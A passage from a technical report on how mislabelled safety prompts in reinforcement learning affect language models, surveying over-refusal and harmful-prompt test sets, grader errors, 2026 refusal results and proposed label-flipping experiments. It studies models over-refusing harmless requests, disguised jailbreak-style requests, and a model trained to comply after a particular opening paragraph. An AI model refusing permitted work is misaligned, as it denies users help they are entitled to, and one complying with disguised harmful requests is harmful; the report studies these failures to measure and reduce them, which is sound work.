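The model trained on imperfect labels refused far fewer harmless prompts than the model trained on human data, and was only slightly less safe. This doesn't show that label errors did little harm, because the two runs differed in their rewards as well as their labels. In the human-data run, one learned reward model scored every answer, and no prompt label determined which rules applied. An earlier version of that run had refused every harmless prompt because of a gap in its comparison data. Mu and colleagues repaired the gap before training the model in the table, but that model's remaining refusals may still come from the comparison data and not from prompt labels.

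The helpfulness score that Mu and colleagues add on every prompt could also have protected the rule-based model from wrong labels. When they dropped this score for the safety prompts and kept only the rules, in a test on a medium-sized model, over-refusal rose slightly, so the score probably accounts for only part of the result. A simpler explanation is that the errors were too few to have much effect. The moderation model labelled about 8% of the prompts that humans marked "comply" as "refuse". If the errors were spread fairly evenly, that rate is well below most of the break-even rates calculated above.

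The human evaluation had little chance of finding clusters of missed harmful requests. Mu and colleagues had filtered its real conversations with the same moderation model, which probably removed the kinds of harmful request it tends to miss. They also tested 1,338 prompts that researchers had labelled by hand, on which the rule-based model did somewhat worse, with 94.0% safe answers and 95.0% of harmless prompts not refused. Those figures are also averages, so a small cluster of prompts on which the model always failed would barely change them.

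## How are the two failures measured on test sets?

Researchers measure over-refusal with borderline prompts, which a model should answer, and unsafe compliance with harmful prompts, many of them disguised. A grader, usually another language model, reads each answer and decides whether the model refused or gave harmful help. People, models or fixed rules label the test prompts, so these labels can be wrong too.

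### Two rates and a score that combines them

The refusal rate on safe prompts is the share of harmless test prompts that a model refuses. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that it answers with harmful content. This can be lower than the share of harmful prompts it doesn't refuse, because a model can respond to a harmful request with harmless advice.

Many papers merge the two rates into an F1 score. Earlier, F1 combined a classifier's precision and recall. Here it combines S, the share of harmful prompts the model handles safely, with C, the share of safe prompts it answers:

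$$F_1 = \frac{2SC}{S + C}$$

A model that responds safely to 99% of harmful prompts and answers 85% of safe ones scores 91.5% on the harmonic mean of the two rates. A model that responds safely to 85% of harmful prompts and answers 99% of safe ones gets the same score, although it gives harmful help fifteen times as often.

F1 can also rank a model trained only for helpfulness above one trained for safety. In the human evaluation by Mu and colleagues, the helpfulness-only model has an F1 of 95.8%. The model trained on human safety data has an F1 of 91.7% because it refused more harmless prompts, although it was never unsafe. This ranking may be right for a general assistant but wrong for a model that handles dangerous subjects, and F1 can't account for the difference because it always gives the two errors equal weight.

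Even separate rates for the two failures can hide a safety gap. Suppose a test has 900 plainly worded harmful prompts and 100 disguised ones. A model that answers all the disguised prompts and none of the plain ones has an attack success rate of 10%, and so does a model that answers a random tenth of each kind. Misrouted prompts would tend to produce the first pattern.

Researchers should therefore report both rates, and split each by kind of prompt: plain harmful requests, harmful requests in each type of disguise, harmless prompts with alarming words, harmless prompts on sensitive topics, and dual-use prompts. Splitting the rates this way takes larger test sets than many papers use. If a model refuses none of 25 prompts of one kind, its true refusal rate on that kind could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

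### Test sets of borderline prompts

XSTest has 250 hand-written safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, such as "kill" in a question about killing a Python process. Others ask about historical events, definitions or the private affairs of fictional characters. The set also has 200 unsafe contrast prompts that look similar but ask for something harmful. These show whether a model that answers the safe prompts can tell the two kinds apart or answers everything.

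In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) automated the writing of borderline prompts and produced about 80,000. They had Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful seed prompts for each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy. After removing duplicates, they had the same model rewrite each seed into five prompts that sound harmful but are not. Early rewrites often moved the crime into a film or added the word "legal", so the final instructions ruled out both.

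Three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) then decided by majority vote whether each rewrite was safe. Mistral-7B, which has no safety moderation, answered the prompts judged unsafe, and a prompt still went into the set if the three models judged its answer safe.

Most newer models refuse few of these prompts, so Cui and colleagues also made a hard subset of roughly 1,300 that several leading models had refused. They warn that this subset amplifies refusal rates. The models used to select the prompts score badly because the prompts were chosen from their refusals. A later model can look better partly because its refusals weren't used in the selection.

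FalseReject, PHTest and EVOREFUSE also contain prompts meant to provoke refusals, and PHTest separates clearly benign prompts from controversial ones. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended the method to image generators by converting harmless text prompts, most of them from WildGuardMix, into image requests. They kept the requests that an open model, Chameleon-7B, often refused.

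### Test sets of harmful prompts

Most prompts in HarmBench and StrongREJECT state the harm openly. HarmBench lists harmful behaviours that researchers can combine with different attack methods, and a classifier trained for the purpose decides whether an answer carries out the behaviour. StrongREJECT has 313 forbidden requests. Its grader records whether the model refused and, if not, rates how specific and how convincing the answer is. Refusals score zero, as do answers too vague and unconvincing to help anyone.

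Two other sets include disguised requests. WildJailbreak contains harmful and harmless requests that language models disguised using jailbreak tactics collected from real conversations. Its test part has almost ten times as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, so its estimate of over-refusal is much less precise than its estimate of unsafe compliance. WildGuardTest, the test part of WildGuardMix, contains harmful and harmless prompts in both plain and adversarial forms, labeled by human annotators.

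A test that uses only undisguised requests cannot find a safety gap that appears only when requests are disguised. For example, the model that Khursheed and colleagues trained to comply after a particular opening paragraph would have looked almost perfectly safe on StrongREJECT's original requests. A test that uses one style of disguise also shows little about how a model responds to others.

### What graders count as a refusal

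The simplest grader searches for stock phrases such as "I cannot". When Cui and colleagues used one on the full OR-Bench set, it differed from GPT-4's grading by only 2.4% for one model and 1.2% for another. Newer models phrase their refusals less predictably. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) gave six commercial models 7,664 prompts from ten public sets and compared phrase matching with two judge models from other companies. Phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, against the judges' 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. It undercounted Claude Opus 5's refusals, giving 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%, because the model refused in a conversational tone.

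Judge models also need precise instructions. Jordan's instructions count correcting a false premise as answering, so telling a user that a fictional character has no passport number is not a refusal. One human reader checked 100 responses and agreed with the judges on 91% of those where the two judges agreed with each other. In seven of the eight cases where the reader disagreed, the judges had wrongly counted an answer as declined.

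Grading each response as either a refusal or an answer misses evasive and partial answers. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that its grader treated referring users to support services as engaging with the request, so models that did this on harmful prompts seemed less safe than they were. On harmless prompts, the same mistake makes a model look more helpful than it is.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) graded answers on a five-step scale from full compliance to no response. Across 19 models, 20.0% of the answers to benign biology requests were refusals and about another 18% were partial or evasive. Counting only refusals would have missed nearly half the cases where the user didn't get a full answer. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) found refusal rates on benign requests of 40.5% with one source of training labels and 45.6%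 with another, but warns that the lower rate does not show that the answers were fuller or more helpful.

Graders agree much less about harm than about refusal. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two judges grade the answers of 21 open-weight models. The over-refusal rates from the two judges correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.990), but the harmful compliance rates correlated weakly (r = 0.356). For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about social groups, one judge rated the answers to 0.11% of the toxic prompts as harmful, and the other rated 1.12% as harmful. The judges disagreed mostly about answers with disclaimers or indirect help.

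A human check of 50 disagreements doesn't show which judge was better. Al Hasan and Biswas report that the human agreed with one judge in 47 cases and with the other in 41, but the two counts can't both be right if the judges disagreed in all 50.

A refusal may also come from a filter outside the model. Jordan found that Anthropic's input classifier blocked 17.4% of OR-Bench's hard prompts for Opus 5, while the model itself refused a further 6.2%. The combined rate measures how often users are refused, but only the model's own refusals can show the effects of its safety training.

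### Wrong labels in the test sets

Cui and colleagues compared their three-model vote with labels from experts, who were the paper's authors and other researchers familiar with the guidelines. The vote passed 96% of the safe prompts and 16% of the harmful ones. If 100 of every 1,000 rewritten prompts were harmful, the share of harmful prompts among those that passed would be:

$$\frac{100 \times 0.16}{900 \times 0.96 + 100 \times 0.16} = \frac{16}{880} \approx 1.8\%$$

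They report that fewer than 10% of the rewrites were harmful, so the true share is probably lower. But 1.8% of 80,000 prompts would be about 1,450 harmful prompts labelled safe. A model that correctly refused only these prompts would have an over-refusal rate of 1.8%, worse than the 0% of a model that answered every prompt.

The hard subset probably has a higher share of wrong labels than the full set. Models refuse harmful prompts more often than safe ones, so choosing prompts that models refuse also selects for harmful prompts mislabelled as safe. If a mislabelled prompt were ten times as likely to be chosen as a safe one, an error rate of 1.8% in the full set would become about 15% in the subset. The factor of ten is an assumption, but a human check of a sample from the subset could measure the error rate directly.

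The vote also rejected 4% of the safe prompts. These may be the most useful ones for finding the effects of misrouting, since a prompt classifier might also mislabel a prompt that three strong models wrongly consider harmful. The second chance through Mistral-7B recovers some of them, but a test set filtered by models will still tend to leave out the harmless prompts that models judge least accurately.

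Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the three voters, refused 88.0% of the hard prompts. Either the other two models often outvoted it, or it refused prompts that it had labelled safe.

Rewriting a test prompt can also change its correct label, as it can in training data. Cheng and colleagues describe a harmless question about the concept of forgery that became a request for a picture of someone forging a signature on a cheque. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash filter out such cases, although the same model had written the prompts, and then checked 100 prompts per category by hand. In every category, more than 92% of the prompts that the model called benign were benign, so the error rate in the worst category could be almost 8%.

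Labels on answers can also be wrong. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests a judge model called Jev, examined cases where Jev disagreed with a published label. In the benign part of JailbreakBench, three of the four answers that Jev seemed to wrongly flag as refusals were explicit refusals labelled "no refusal". Three of nine disputed StrongREJECT answers were deflections scored as harmful. These counts are small, and the check could not find labelling errors that Jev also made.

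The effect of label errors in a test set depends on whether they are random. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of test sets that combine text and images, shows that swapping the safe and unsafe labels in a random share ε of paired cases multiplies the measured gap by 1 − 2ε on average, the same factor given earlier for misrouted training prompts. Random errors can only shrink that gap, but errors that depend on the model's scores could enlarge it. A blinded check cast doubt on the labels in the "offensive" category, though the human check covered only 20 items.

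Some researchers filter the test sets before using them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tests on 962 OR-Bench prompts that remained after manual filtering and on 214 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, and counts indirect refusals as refusals. Filtering may give a fairer result, but the scores can't be compared directly with those on the full sets.

### When training and testing overlap

A test set stops measuring how a model handles unfamiliar prompts once the model has trained on it. Kim and colleagues used OR-Bench prompts to train TARS, so they measured over-refusal on XSTest. Zhou and colleagues likewise tested SARA on a different borderline set from the one it trained on. *Safety Mid-Training* used different WildJailbreak prompts for training and testing, but both sets disguise harmful requests in the same style, so the measured attack success rate may understate how often other disguises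 would succeed.

Some of the sets are also built partly from others. Many OVERT prompts began as WildGuardMix prompts, and WildGuardMix itself draws on XSTest, according to Cheng and colleagues. Removing exact duplicates from the training data would not remove a rewritten version of a test prompt.

The grader can overlap with training too. If the judge that supplied the reward also grades the test, the policy scores well for any habit that the judge wrongly rewarded in training. Mu and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their automatic evaluation, which is one reason their human ratings matter. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* uses the StrongREJECT score in its safety reward, so a low StrongREJECT score after training would be weaker evidence of safety than the same result from an unrelated grader.

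If the prompt classifier also helps choose the test prompts, as in the human evaluation by Mu and colleagues, the test set may leave out the disguised requests that the classifier misses. People or an unrelated model should therefore choose at least part of it.

### Results for models tested in 2026

Jordan ran the six models in August 2026, collecting one answer per prompt. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused. The first three test sets contain prompts labelled harmless, so a lower percentage is better, and the last two contain harmful ones.

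| Model | XSTest (safe) | OR-Bench (hard) | FalseReject | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, model's own refusals | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 80.8 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, with blocked prompts added | 1.6 | 23.6 | 28.7 | 97.1 | 94.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 97.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 97.4 | 94.2 |
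| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 97.4 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 82.2 |

XSTest no longer separates these models, which refused between one and seven of its 250 safe prompts. FalseReject still shows large differences among them, with rates from 15.2% to 45.2%. XSTest remains useful for small models, including most of those in the training experiments described earlier.

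The harmful columns show refusals, which don't give attack success rates because some of the prompts a model didn't refuse may have received safe answers. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is probably too low for the whole service, because the table leaves out the 146 of 7,664 prompts that OpenAI's filters blocked.

For open-weight models, Al Hasan and Biswas published the largest audit, in May 2026, though it includes no models released that year. It counts a harmful prompt as a failure only if the answer contains unsafe content. These are some of its results on OR-Bench:

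| Model | Safe prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two failure rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032), so a model can have both faults, as Airavata does, or neither. Cui and colleagues, however, found that models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The difference is probably partly due to the measures. A model that refuses more of everything raises both of Cui and colleagues' rates, whereas in the audit, safe answers to harmful prompts also count as successes. The two studies also tested different models, and Cui and colleagues calculated their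 correlation on the hard subset.

The audit reports that Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, but no whole number of refusals out of 250 gives that percentage. Nineteen out of 450 does, so the audit seems to have divided by all of XSTest's prompts, safe and unsafe. If so, the model refused 7.6% of the safe ones.

To test how models handle dual-use requests, Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set had the same task but a different target: a human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls. They assigned each target's risk level by applying fixed rules to data from public databases. They also wrote 15 openly harmful prompts that any model should refuse. The table gives refusal rates for seven of the 19 models they tested in May 2026.

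| Model | Human protein | Dangerous pathogen | Toxin or most tightly controlled organism | Openly harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
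| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate, but its rate barely varied with risk level. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many human-protein requests as Opus 4.6, but no more in the riskiest group, where Opus 4.6 already refused every request. The Claude results may reflect Anthropic's filters as well as the models, since 99.8% of the refusals by its four models gave the same reason.

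These scores come from a single domain and one short system prompt. In a smaller test with four other system prompts, the refusal rates of the Claude models varied by at most 6.7 points, while those of the three other models varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points.

To rank the models, Weidener and colleagues subtract the refusal rate on human proteins from the refusal rate on the riskiest targets, a measure called Youden's J. Grok 4.20 scores highest at 0.787, followed by Opus 4.6 at 0.667, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.13. The measure treats every refusal in the riskiest group as correct, although those prompts describe legitimate research. A researcher who thought models should answer them would rank Gemini 3.1 Pro well above Grok 4.20 on the same data.

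## How can a failure be traced to a wrong label?

Suppose a safety-trained model refuses questions about painkillers. A prompt classifier may have sent similar questions to a refusal judge during training, but several other faults could produce the same refusals. A test set measures how often the model refuses, but it can't show which fault is responsible.

### Other causes of the same failures

Some failures start in supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning begins. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) cites earlier evidence that even a little safety data at this stage changes how often a model refuses and can make it refuse harmless requests. Preference data can instead make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators marked the safer of two answers, but *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026)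 reports that GPT-4o-mini rated the preferred answer unsafe in 82.2% of pairs. A model could learn to comply with harmful requests from these pairs even if every prompt label were correct.

Other failures start in pretraining. Lu and colleagues conclude that over-refusal arises because a base model learns similar representations of harmful and borderline prompts.

The mix of prompts also affects safety. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), increasing the share of general data in a training blend of general and safety data made models less safe at every size tested.

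A judge can also make mistakes on correctly labeled prompts. *Jev-as-a-Reward* tracked harmful answers that its judge confidently passed as safe. These became rarer during training when the reward was the judge's probability. When that probability was rounded to 0 or 1, they became more common in both Llama runs. They rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points on medical and mental-health prompts, but by only 1.1 and 1.2 points on the rest. A prompt classifier that missed harmful prompts on one topic would produce a similar pattern, but here the prompts and their labels had not changed. A second reference judge found no significant change on the health prompts, so the pattern is uncertain.

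Finally, the test conditions may have caused the failure. In the protein-design tests by Weidener and colleagues, some models' refusal rates depended heavily on the system prompt (the developer's instructions that precede the user's request).

Each of these causes has its own check:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised or preference data | Test the model saved just before reinforcement learning | The failure is already there |
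| Similarity learned in pretraining | Train again with hand-checked labels | The failure remains |
| Mix of prompts | Change the share of harmful prompts and keep the labels | The failure grows or shrinks with the share |
| Judge errors | Have people grade answers to correctly routed prompts | The judge marks down good answers or passes harmful ones |
| System prompt | Repeat the test with another system prompt, or none | The failure rate changes |

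More than one check can find a cause for the same failure. For example, a model that refused painkiller questions before reinforcement learning may still refuse them afterwards because wrong labels kept the helpfulness reward from correcting the refusals.

### An experiment that would isolate label errors

A researcher could measure the effect of wrong labels directly by training the same starting model on the same prompts with the same judges and flipping a known share of the labels. In a pool of 1,000 harmless prompts (250 of them borderline) and 1,000 harmful prompts (250 of them disguised), flipping 150 labels in one group gives that group a 15% error rate, but the effect should depend on which 150 are flipped.

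| Condition | Labels flipped | Share of the hard prompts mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 0% |
| Random false positives | 150 harmless prompts | About 15% of borderline prompts |
| Concentrated false positives | 150 borderline prompts | 60% of borderline prompts |
| Random false negatives | 150 harmful prompts | About 15% of disguised prompts |
| Concentrated false negatives | 150 disguised prompts | 60% of disguised prompts |

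If the earlier break-even calculation holds, random flips should mostly slow learning, while mislabeling 60% of the hard prompts should be enough to make refusal earn more reward on the borderline prompts and compliance earn more on the disguised ones. Repeating the experiment with 50 flips would mislabel only 20% of the hard prompts, so the model should still learn the correct behavior even when the errors are concentrated there. If either prediction is wrong, the calculation leaves out something important.

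For the result to be meaningful, people need to check the original labels before flipping any, because flipping a label that was already wrong corrects it. Each flipped label has to stay flipped for the whole run, as a classifier's mistake would. Flipping labels also changes how many prompts the safety judge receives. With 150 false positives, it receives 1,150 of the 2,000 prompts instead of 1,000. This change is the same in the random and concentrated conditions, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. Comparing either condition with the control requires another control run, trained on 1,150 harmful and 850 harmless prompts, all correctly labelled, to remove the effect of this change.

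Choosing the starting model is harder. *FalseReject* (2025) fine-tuned base models so that instruction-tuned models' existing safety training would not confound its results. That works for supervised training, but with GRPO, a base model that almost never refuses might show no effect of false positives because it produces almost no refusals for the judge to reward. Running the experiment from two starting models, one that seldom refuses and one that often does, would avoid mistaking this result for tolerance of label errors.

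### How many prompts and how many runs

Suppose the control model refuses 5% of safe test prompts and the model trained on flipped labels refuses 8%. For two refusal rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n separate prompts, the standard error of the difference is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

| Safe prompts per model | Standard error | 95% interval for the 3-point rise |
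|---|---|---|
| 250 (the size of XSTest's safe part) | 2.2 points | −1.3 to +7.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | +0.8 to +5.2 points |

With 250 prompts, the data are compatible with no rise. Detecting a true rise of this size 80% of the time takes about 1,050 prompts per model.

The formula assumes that the two samples are independent. Testing both models on the same prompts can give stronger evidence, because the comparison then depends only on the prompts where the models differ. If the second model refused everything the first refused plus eight more of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If it refused 20 new prompts but answered 12 that the first had refused, the net rise would still be eight, but the evidence would be weak.

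Even a clear difference between two models may not come from their labels, because training is partly random. *Jev-as-a-Reward* trained a model twice with each recipe, changing only the random seed. With one Qwen recipe, the two models refused 10.0% and 20.8% of XSTest's safe prompts. With another, they refused 74.3% and 17.7% of OR-Bench's hard prompts.

The paired runs of the ten recipes imply a standard deviation between seeds of about 4 points on XSTest and 20 points on OR-Bench's hard prompts. With five seeds per condition, the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of about 2.6 points on XSTest and 13 on OR-Bench, and adding test prompts would barely reduce it. An experiment of this size could therefore detect a large increase in refusals on borderline prompts, but not a rise from 5% to 8%. These estimates are rough because they rest on two runs per recipe, and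 other recipes may vary less between seeds. Averaging several checkpoints of each run might help, since the paper reports that checkpoints of one run often differ more than the recipes do at any single checkpoint.

Plesner and colleagues report about 64 GPU-hours for each run on an 8-billion-parameter model. At that rate, five conditions with five seeds each would take 1,600 GPU-hours, which is moderate for a laboratory but high for most academic groups.

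### The nearest existing experiments

No published study appears to have flipped the labels of safety prompts in reinforcement learning and measured the effect on both over-refusal and unsafe compliance. The math-problem experiment by Khursheed and colleagues comes closest for false negatives, but it did not test false positives, random errors, or a smaller share of errors.

Parts of the design can come from experiments with other kinds of reward. Plesner and colleagues reversed the scores of 20% of answer groups in programming tasks. The 95% interval for the effect ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so even with three to six seeds they could not rule out a modest loss.

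Other researchers varied the two types of error separately. A false positive here is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and averaged three seeds over six maths benchmarks. Accuracy was 48.4% with clean rewards, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) flipped the scores of individual answers in coding tasks and ran each setting five times. According to Gupta and Joshi, its model also did worse when most errors were false positives, with the reward equally informative overall.

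These results support testing the two directions of prompt-label error separately, which Gupta and Joshi recommend for any study of reward errors, along with reporting seeds and results by category. The results don't show which direction is worse, because a wrong prompt label changes the standard used to judge a whole group of answers instead of misjudging one answer.

*SAFER* (2025) flipped labels in safety data at rates from 0.5% to 5%, choosing pairs whose flips would damage the reward model's judgement of safety. It then measured how the reward model trained on this data scored on safety and on general chat. The labels marked which of two answers was better, and the study tested only the reward model, so it does not show how a policy would respond.

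### Splitting failures by cause

Researchers have split failures by cause in a related problem, in which models often answer harmful requests in languages with little training data after refusing them in English. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in widely used languages but 43.9% in six low-resource ones, such as Swahili and Amharic. When a model answers a harmful request, either it didn't recognise the request as harmful or it did and answered anyway, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

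To separate them, Aziz and colleagues built a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They trained it on widely used languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. When the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the method adds to the activations a pattern associated with harmfulness, which makes refusal more likely. When it labels a prompt harmless, the method removes that pattern. Every harmful prompt that still gets an answer then falls into one of two groups:

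| Model | Harmful prompts still answered (of 3,432) | Classifier had labelled the prompt harmless | Classifier was right, but the model answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,281 | 412 (32.2%) | 869 (67.8%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 315 | 295 (93.7%) | 20 (6.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,786 | 888 (49.7%) | 898 (50.3%) |

A better classifier would address most of Gemma's remaining failures but only a third of Qwen's. Classifier errors account for 89% of Qwen's remaining failures in Burmese but 23% in Amharic, so choosing a repair from the average across languages would lead to the wrong one for at least one of them.

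The split probably overstates how many failures the classifier caused, because a correct label would not have guaranteed a refusal. Aziz and colleagues ran a second test that can be used to estimate the number, on harmful prompts in five varieties of Indonesian and related languages. They compared the usual method with a version that added the harmfulness pattern to every prompt, which is equivalent to perfect labels because all the prompts were harmful. Refusals rose from 68.1% to 71.5% for Qwen, from 88.7% to 92.7% for Gemma and from 60.4% to 62.4% for Llama. Perfect labels would have removed about a third of Gemma's remaining failures, a tenth of Qwen's and a twentieth of Llama's.

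This classifier runs at inference, not during training, so each of its mistakes directly affects one answer. A prompt classifier in a training pipeline labels prompts before the model is tested, and a mistake on one training prompt can affect many test answers or none. Using the same split there therefore requires an extra step that connects test failures to training prompts.

### Diagnosing a finished run

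A developer who can't afford to retrain can start by relabelling a random sample of the training prompts by hand, without seeing the original labels. In the earlier example of 10,000 harmless prompts, the classifier mislabelled 240 of the 400 questions about medicines and 60 of the other 9,600 prompts. A random sample of 200 would contain about six wrong labels, and five of them would probably be on questions about medicines. Random sampling works less well for false negatives. If one in a thousand prompts labelled harmless is actually harmful, a sample of 200 will most likely contain none of them.

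Relabellers need the written policy that the original labels were meant to follow, because relabelling under a different policy would count policy disagreements as classifier errors. When *CourtGuard* (2026) relabelled PKU-SafeRLHF under a stricter rubric, the label changes were systematic. Most concerned borderline answers that presented harm-related facts neutrally, which the original annotators had treated as safe.

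The developer next checks whether the model's test failures lie near misrouted training prompts. For each harmless test prompt that the model refused, and for an equal number that it answered, the developer finds the five training prompts with the most similar internal representations and has people relabel them. Suppose that 18 of 60 refused prompts have a misrouted prompt among their five neighbours, compared with 6 of 60 answered prompts. The gap of 20 percentage points is almost three times its standard error of 7, so misrouted prompts and failures occur together. People relabel at most 600 training prompts, and the method also works for false negatives because the search starts from the model's failures.

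A refused prompt's nearness to a misrouted one does not prove that the wrong label caused the refusal, because Xue and colleagues showed that refusals also spread from correctly labelled harmful prompts. For example, a refused question about painkillers may sit near both a misrouted question about sleeping pills and a correctly labelled request about poisoning. The answered prompts in the comparison should therefore be about as close to correctly labelled harmful prompts as the refused ones are. Otherwise the check may attribute refusals to wrong labels when they spread from correct ones.

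Data attribution offers a more direct link by estimating how much each training example changed a model. Habibi and colleagues simulated one training step on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for each of 200 fine-tuning examples and measured how it shifted a simple model of refusal built on 75 internal features. Retraining without the examples that mainly affected unintended features raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points compared with training on all the examples. But the simple model predicted refusals only moderately well (63.9% to 69.6% accuracy), and the examples came from supervised training. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also warns that a single type of attribution method may show only part of how data influenced a model.

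If several of these checks point to the same prompts, the developer can correct their labels and train again. To test whether any gain comes from those prompts, the developer can do a second run that instead corrects an equal number of wrong labels elsewhere in the pool. Both runs need several seeds, because the difference between two seeds can be larger than the effect of the correction.

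## What limits the damage from a wrong label?

Developers can try to produce fewer wrong labels, check every answer regardless of its prompt's label, or score safety and helpfulness together so that the label matters less. A useful way to compare these remedies is to look at how each one rewards answers to mislabeled prompts.

Two misrouted prompts can serve as test cases. One is the question about alcohol and sleeping pills, labelled harmful. The other is the request to break into someone's email account, presented as a scene in a novel and labelled harmless. Suppose a harm judge and a helpfulness judge would score the answers like this:

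| Prompt | Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping pills | Short refusal | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Sleeping pills | Explanation of the risk | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Email account | Short refusal | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Email account | Full instructions | 0.1 | 1.0 |

With plain routing, only the safety scores count for the pill question, so a refusal scores 0.3 higher than the explanation. Only the helpfulness scores count for the email request, so the instructions score 0.8 higher than a refusal. As a result, the policy learns the wrong behaviour for both prompts.

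### Moving the threshold

Most classifiers give a probability that a prompt is harmful, and the developer picks a threshold above which prompts are labeled harmful. Suppose the classifier gives the harmless pill question 0.6 and the harmful email request 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 corrects the email request's label but not the pill question's, and raising it to 0.7 does the reverse. No threshold corrects both, because the harmless prompt has the higher probability.

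If the probabilities are calibrated, so that a fifth of the prompts rated 0.2 really are harmful, the best threshold depends only on the costs of the two errors. Labelling a prompt harmful risks an expected cost of (1 − c)C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. Labelling it harmless risks c·C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. The two are equal at:

$$t^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

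A developer who considers a false negative nine times as bad as a false positive should set the threshold at 0.1. In the earlier pool of 100,000 prompts, the classifier had 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. If a lower threshold raised these to 99% and 8%, the classifier would miss 20 harmful prompts instead of 100, but it would send 7,840 harmless prompts to the safety judge instead of 1,960. Each prompt that is still misrouted would get the wrong reward at full strength.

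### Reviewing disputed prompts

A developer can run two classifiers and ask people to read the prompts on which they disagree. If the classifiers err independently at rates e₁ and e₂, the share of prompts that people must read and the share of wrong labels that nobody notices are:

$$\text{read} = e_1(1-e_2) + e_2(1-e_1), \qquad \text{unnoticed} = e_1 e_2$$

If two classifiers each mislabel 10% of prompts independently, and people review the prompts on which they disagree, people would read 1,800 of 10,000 prompts. With correct reviews, 100 wrong labels would remain, compared with 1,000 from one classifier. A reviewed prompt gets the right reward if the reviewer is right. A prompt that both classifiers mislabel gets the same wrong reward as it would with one classifier.

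Real classifiers share many of their mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* measured this for models that judge answers rather than prompts. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers in WildGuardTest. LlamaGuard-3 missed 15 of those 30, and WildGuard missed 16. If LlamaGuard-3's errors had been independent of Jev's, it would have missed only about 3. A disagreement check with either model would therefore have exposed only about half of Jev's confident errors. Prompt classifiers probably share mistakes in a similar way, since disguises that fool one guard model often fool another.

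Human annotators don't always agree either. In the same study, two annotators labelled 200 answers under shared guidelines, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### A separate route for unclear prompts

A pipeline can handle prompts with middling classifier probabilities separately instead of labeling them. The simplest option is to drop them, so the model learns nothing from those that would have been mislabeled. But this would also remove many borderline prompts, and training on those with a helpfulness reward is one of the main ways to stop refusals from spreading.

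Another choice is to score them for both qualities:

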